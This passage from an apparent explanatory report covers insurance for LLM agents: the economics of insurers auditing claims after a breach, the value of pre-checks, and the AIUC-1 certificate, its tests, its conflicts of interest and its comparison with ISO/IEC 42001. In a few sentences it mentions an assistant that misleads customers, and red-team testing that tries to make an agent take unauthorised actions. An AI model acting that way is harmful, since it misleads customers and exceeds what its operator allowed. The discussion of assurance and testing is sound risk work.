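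The court dismissed Columbia's suit in July 2015 because the policy required the parties to attempt mediation first, and it did not decide whether the exclusion applied. Neither case establishes how a court would treat a false or outdated answer about an LLM safeguard. They do show that an insurer can go back and examine the application form after a large loss, and that a partial safeguard is enough to start a dispute.

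A fairer clause would require the retailer to report material changes within a set time. AIUC says these could include changes to the model or its version, the instructions, the retrieval sources, the tools, the approval thresholds, the logging, and the number or type of customers. AIUC would repeat only the checks that a change affects, provided the company can show that the rest of the system stayed the same. For instance, if the retailer raised its refund limit from $200 to $500, the assessor would retest payments but could skip retesting the accuracy of the retrieval index.

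### Auditing only after a loss

Travelers checked the MFA answers after the attack. This can be sensible for an insurer, because most customers never make a claim and checking them all in advance costs money. *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (Panda, Woods and colleagues, 2019) models when auditing after an incident pays off for the insurer.

Panda and colleagues interviewed nine British underwriters. Eight used application forms and seven telephoned applicants, but only three used external audits and one visited the premises. They also collected 26 pricing schemes that insurers had filed in California. Discounts for security ran up to 25 per cent of the premium, and individual underwriters decided the size case by case.

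In the model, some companies have invested in a security control and others have not. The insurer knows the share of each but cannot tell which kind a particular applicant is. Any applicant can claim the discount, and the insurer grants it without checking. If a breach follows, the insurer can pay the loss, or first pay for an audit that always reveals whether the company has the control. After an audit, the insurer pays the loss in full if the control is there and nothing if it is missing.

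Let L be the loss, A the cost of the audit, and h the share of companies claiming the discount that really have the control. An insurer that never audits pays L for every breach. One that always audits pays A each time, plus L for the honest share:

Audit if hL + A < L, or h < 1 − A/L

Panda and colleagues used a median loss of 170,000 dollars. Their estimates of audit costs ran from 5,000 to 100,000 dollars:

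| Cost of an audit | Audit only if the honest share is below |
|---|---|
| $5,000 | 97% |
| $25,000 | 85% |
| $100,000 | 41% |

The insurer never audits if enough companies have invested in the control to keep the share of honest claims above the limit even when every company claims the discount. In that case, every company without the control claims the discount too. When fewer companies have invested, the insurer audits some claims, and only some companies without the control risk lying.

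The audits must be frequent enough to remove the profit from lying. For a company that cares only about its average cost, the necessary frequency is the discount divided by the expected loss. In Panda and colleagues' example, the premium is 3,630 dollars and the chance of a breach is 1.5 per cent a year:

Discount: 0.25 × 3,630 ≈ 908 dollars

Expected loss: 0.015 × 170,000 = 2,550 dollars

908 / 2,550 ≈ 36%

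The insurer would have to audit about 36 per cent of breaches among companies that claimed the discount. With a 5 per cent discount, it would have to audit only 7 per cent. A generous discount therefore requires more auditing because it gives applicants more reason to lie. Even less auditing would deter a company that fears a ruinous loss.

In simulations against a policyholder who followed the model, this mixed strategy earned the insurer more than simple rules such as always or never auditing. With the highest discount and audit cost, its advantage over never auditing reached 60 per cent of the annual premium. Writing three years before the Travelers case, Panda and colleagues knew of only one insurer that had refused a cyber claim over security practices. They inferred that most insurers never audited, although some refusals may have ended in private settlements.

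The case for waiting until a breach to audit is strongest for small policies. In this example, checking each applicant would cost at least 5,000 dollars, more than the premium. Auditing after every breach would cost an average of 75 dollars per policy (0.015 × 5,000).

The model probably understates the value of an audit after a breach, because it leaves out a clue. Companies without the control have more breaches, so a breach is itself a sign that the control may be missing. Panda and colleagues use an estimate that a firewall cuts losses by 80 per cent, which they treat as an 80 per cent lower chance of a breach. If 90 per cent of the companies claiming the discount have a firewall, they produce only 64 per cent of that group's breaches:

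(0.90 × 0.20) / (0.90 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 1) ≈ 64%

An insurer would pay for a 25,000 dollar audit if it used the 64 per cent figure, but not if it used the 90 per cent figure.

Other simplifications matter more for an LLM deployment. In the model, an audit is always right and settles the dispute, but a real refusal to pay can lead to years in court. The policyholder has already decided whether to invest in security, so the model cannot show whether the threat of an audit improves it. The model also groups careless companies with dishonest ones, but the threat of an audit deters only someone who knows the answer is wrong. The retailer's manager may believe that the filter covers the phone app.

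An audit after a loss also needs evidence from before the loss. Before an assessor arrives, the retailer may have replaced the model, repaired the filter and deleted the conversations. A policy that relies on later audits should therefore require the retailer to keep its logs and configuration history, and to regularly deposit hashes of them outside the company. Even with these records, an insurer's refusal to pay the claim does not help a customer whom the assistant has already misled.

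### What a reliable check is worth

Checking in advance makes more sense when the credit is large. Suppose an insurer gives 100,000 dollars off to every applicant who answers yes to a question about output filters, and 40 per cent of those answers are wrong. Suppose too that a working filter really reduces expected claims by 100,000 dollars. The insurer's average overpayment per "yes" is

0.40 × 100,000 = 40,000 dollars

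A reliable check that costs 15,000 dollars would save the insurer a net 25,000 dollars per applicant. It would break even if 15 per cent of the answers were wrong.

Few checks are perfectly reliable. If this check catches three-quarters of the wrong answers, it saves 30,000 dollars and the gain falls to 15,000 dollars. If it catches fewer than 37.5 per cent, it costs more than it saves. It may also fail some applicants who deserve the credit, who could then switch to another insurer. For a credit of 1,000 dollars, the average overpayment would be only 400 dollars, so the insurer could afford little more than a few minutes looking at the filter's settings on the applicant's screen.

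The insurer could check one applicant in five at random. The average cost per applicant falls to 3,000 dollars, but the average saving falls to 8,000, a much worse result than checking everyone. Random checks could do better if announcing them made applicants more careful. If the announcement alone reduced wrong answers from 40 to 10 per cent, the insurer would overpay an average of 8,000 dollars per applicant on the wrong answers it did not check (0.80 × 0.10 × 100,000) and spend 3,000 on checks. The total of 11,000 is less than the 15,000 it would spend on checking everyone. The size of that reduction is a guess, but an insurer could measure it by announcing the checks to only half of its applicants.

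The size of the credit is the least certain number in the example, because there is no good estimate of how much a required control saves in cyber insurance. If a working filter reduces claims by only 60,000 dollars, the insurer also overpays 40,000 on each correct answer. The average overpayment then rises to 64,000 dollars. A perfect check removes only 40,000 of that, because the other 24,000 comes from the credit being too large.

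A yes-or-no credit also doesn't reflect how well the safeguard works. The retailer's original filter stopped only 18 per cent of bad promises. If stopping all of them were worth 100,000 dollars, the credit for that filter would be about 18,000 dollars. An insurer that scaled its credit this way would give the retailer a reason to connect the phone app.

### AIUC-1

An insurer can rely on a certificate instead of checking each applicant itself. The best-developed certificate for AI agents is AIUC-1. AIUC launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million in investment. Its chief executive, Rune Kvist, compares the standard to SOC 2 and expects AI liability insurance to become as common as cyber insurance, according to Fortune (2025). Insurance Journal (2025) describes the standard as one of the company's three pillars.

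AIUC developed AIUC-1 with the law firm Orrick, the Cloud Security Alliance and the research organisation MITRE. A consortium of more than 250 security leaders from large companies also takes part, according to an announcement by KPMG, which has a certified AI product. Aguardic's *AIUC-1 Has 51 Requirements. Here's Which Ones You Can Actually Automate* (2026) counts 51 requirements as of March 2026, some mandatory and some optional, in six domains: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society.

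An AIUC-1 certificate lasts 12 months, and its holder must pass technical tests every quarter. *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), published by Mindgard, a company that sells AI security testing, describes automated runs of more than 5,000 adversarial scenarios, plus manual testing for attacks that a script cannot carry out. Many of the scenarios are variations of the same attack, so the total needs the same scrutiny as any red team's count of attempts. Because a voice assistant and a coding agent face different attacks, an underwriter should ask how many of the scenarios tested whether the specific agent under review could be made to misuse its tools.

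AIUC revises the standard every quarter. The January 2026 revision changed dozens of requirements and added a large group for voice agents. Frequent revision lets the standard keep up with new attacks, but two companies with the same certificate may have met different requirements. AIUC recommends that an assurance record state the version of the criteria, and a policy that mentions the certificate should do the same.

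### What documents confirm and what tests confirm

Under the requirements, an auditor gets very different evidence for each safeguard. The requirement numbers in the table are from early and mid-2026, and later revisions may have changed them.

| Safeguard | Related requirements | What documents can confirm | What testing can confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | E015, log model activity | That the software has a logging function and what it should record | Completeness, but only if someone compares the log with outside records |
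| Output filter | B009, limits on what outputs reveal | That a filter exists and how the company set it | Whether attacks get through the whole system |
| Retrieval grounding | D002, third-party tests for hallucinations | Who tested, how and when | How often the agent invents facts on the test questions |
| Human escalation | D003.4, human approval of sensitive actions | That the approval step exists, and past approvals | Whether the agent can act without approval |
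| Red-teaming | B001, adversarial robustness, and D004, tests of tool calls | The tester's qualifications, the findings and the fixes | Whether attacks succeed against this version |

Logging has the weakest evidence. myctrl.tools' *Log model activity*, an entry in an online directory of controls, lists E015 as mandatory, with a check every 12 months. The typical evidence for its core part is a screenshot of the logging code or configuration. A screenshot can show that logging was in place on one day, but it would look the same whether the log held all of the retailer's million monthly calls or was missing 30,000 of them. According to aiuc1.pages.dev's *Accountability*, an unofficial summary, E015 also calls for tamper-evident storage, but that would not reveal the missing calls.

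Hallucination testing is much stronger. The same directory's entry for D002, *Third-party testing for hallucinations*, requires outside experts to test at least every three months and to record their method and qualifications. An underwriter can ask for the test report and see the questions, the graders and the definition of a hallucination. The results still may not apply to the retailer's own policy pages if the questions came from somewhere else.

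For actions, the tool settings, spending limits and call records in AIUC's refund example correspond to D003.1, D003.2 and D003.3. Human approval, D003.4, is an optional supplement. Under D004.1, a tester then tries to make the agent take unauthorised actions, access restricted data and make decisions outside its role. These controls work well together because the tester attacks the limits that the auditor has read about. But testing whether the approval step can be skipped does not measure whether the person approving refunds notices a wrong one. The retailer would still need to plant errors to measure that.

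Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, adds that documents alone can satisfy some requirements in the safety and society domains. Mindgard describes adversarial testing as mandatory for safety. Both can be right, since a domain can require adversarial testing while some of its requirements need only a written policy. A buyer has to read the report to find out which requirements were tested.

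The scope needs equal care. Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, points out that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so a company decides what counts as one and which one to certify. The retailer could submit its web chat for certification and leave out the phone app. With quarterly tests, a harmful change would also go unnoticed for six weeks on average, during which the retailer would handle about 300,000 conversations.

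### One company in several roles

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, issues the certificates and arranges the insurance. Zeltser compares this to credit rating agencies, which took payment from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. The security researcher Zack Korman has argued that the arrangement creates a conflict of interest at every step. If AIUC tested a company strictly, it could lose that company as both a certification and an insurance customer.

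The deployer also chooses and pays its auditor, as it does for SOC 2. The first accredited firm, Schellman, describes itself as an independent assessor that does no consulting. That removes one conflict of interest, but an auditor known for failing clients may still lose them to a more lenient competitor. Sensiba (2026) announced full accreditation in November, so deployers now have more choice, which is good for prices but could make audits less strict.

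Accounts differ on who does the testing. According to Zeltser, AIUC runs the technical tests while auditors collect evidence and write the reports. According to Mindgard, the accredited auditor is responsible for performing and validating the tests. A "third-party" test by AIUC is independent of the deployer but not of the company that earns money from the insurance, so an underwriter should ask who ran each test.

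AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, since AIUC would directly bear losses on certified agents. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes a similar argument for AI regulation in general, that if liability insurance were required, insurers would risk their own capital on their risk assessments.

The reply is weaker than it sounds, because AIUC does not seem to carry most of the risk. According to Mindgard, it designs, prices and sells the policies on behalf of a licensed insurer, which pays the claims. Mindgard names Beazley as one such partner. AIUC earns commission, and may earn more when claims are low. Take an invented policy with a premium of 100,000 dollars, a commission of 15 per cent and a badly guarded agent whose expected claims are 150,000:

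Insurer: 100,000 − 15,000 − 150,000 = −65,000 dollars

AIUC: +15,000 dollars

Losses on the policies would hurt AIUC if part of its commission depended on them, or if they led the insurer to end the partnership. These incentives work slowly, though, and a young company that needs customers may care more about selling certificates this year. The insurer behind the policy has a stronger reason to be strict, so its own review of the test results would be more reassuring than AIUC's promise. AIUC could answer much of the criticism by publishing how many applicants fail and how its commission depends on claims.

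Some companies already get insurance along with a certificate. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, took out the first policy backed by AIUC-1, according to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. Stan (2026), in *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance*, reports that in August 2026 Lovable became the first coding-agent platform with the certificate, which came with underwriting from the Lloyd's insurance market. These policies are too recent for their claims to show whether certified agents cause fewer losses.

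An insurer that accepts the certificate should be careful about making it a condition of cover. According to Mindgard, AIUC has not published what happens when a company fails a quarterly test or how long the company has to fix the problem. If cover required a valid certificate, one failed test could leave the retailer uninsured mid-year. It would be safer to record on the application that the retailer held the certificate on a given date, require the retailer to report a failed test, and agree in advance how long it has to repair the fault. The Cloud Security Alliance lists AIUC-1 certificates in its public registry, so an underwriter can check one without relying on the applicant's copy.

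In October 2026 the AICPA, which sets the SOC 2 criteria, joined AIUC in offering a combined assessment. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that they present it as the first comprehensive independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes it as SOC 2 and AIUC-1 together. The combined assessment could cover the LLM when a SOC 2 report leaves it out. It also involves a professional body that has no insurance to sell, though AIUC's requirements are still the part that deals with agents.

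### ISO/IEC 42001

The main alternative certificate, ISO/IEC 42001, is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. An auditor checks whether the company assigns responsibility, assesses risks, keeps records and corrects problems. The standard requires no technical test of a particular agent, so the retailer could be certified without anyone testing whether its assistant grants forbidden refunds.

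ISO/IEC 42001 has the advantage of independence, because separate accreditation bodies approve the firms that issue its certificates and its publisher sells no insurance. The American accreditation body ANAB granted its first accreditation for the standard in September 2024, according to Sensiba, which assesses companies against both ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1. Zeltser advises buyers to look for both, since AIUC-1 concerns the agent and ISO/IEC 42001 concerns the organisation around it. For the refund assistant, ISO/IEC 42001 makes it more likely that somebody must approve a change to the refund limit, while AIUC-1's tests show whether the agent obeyed the limit on the day it was tested.
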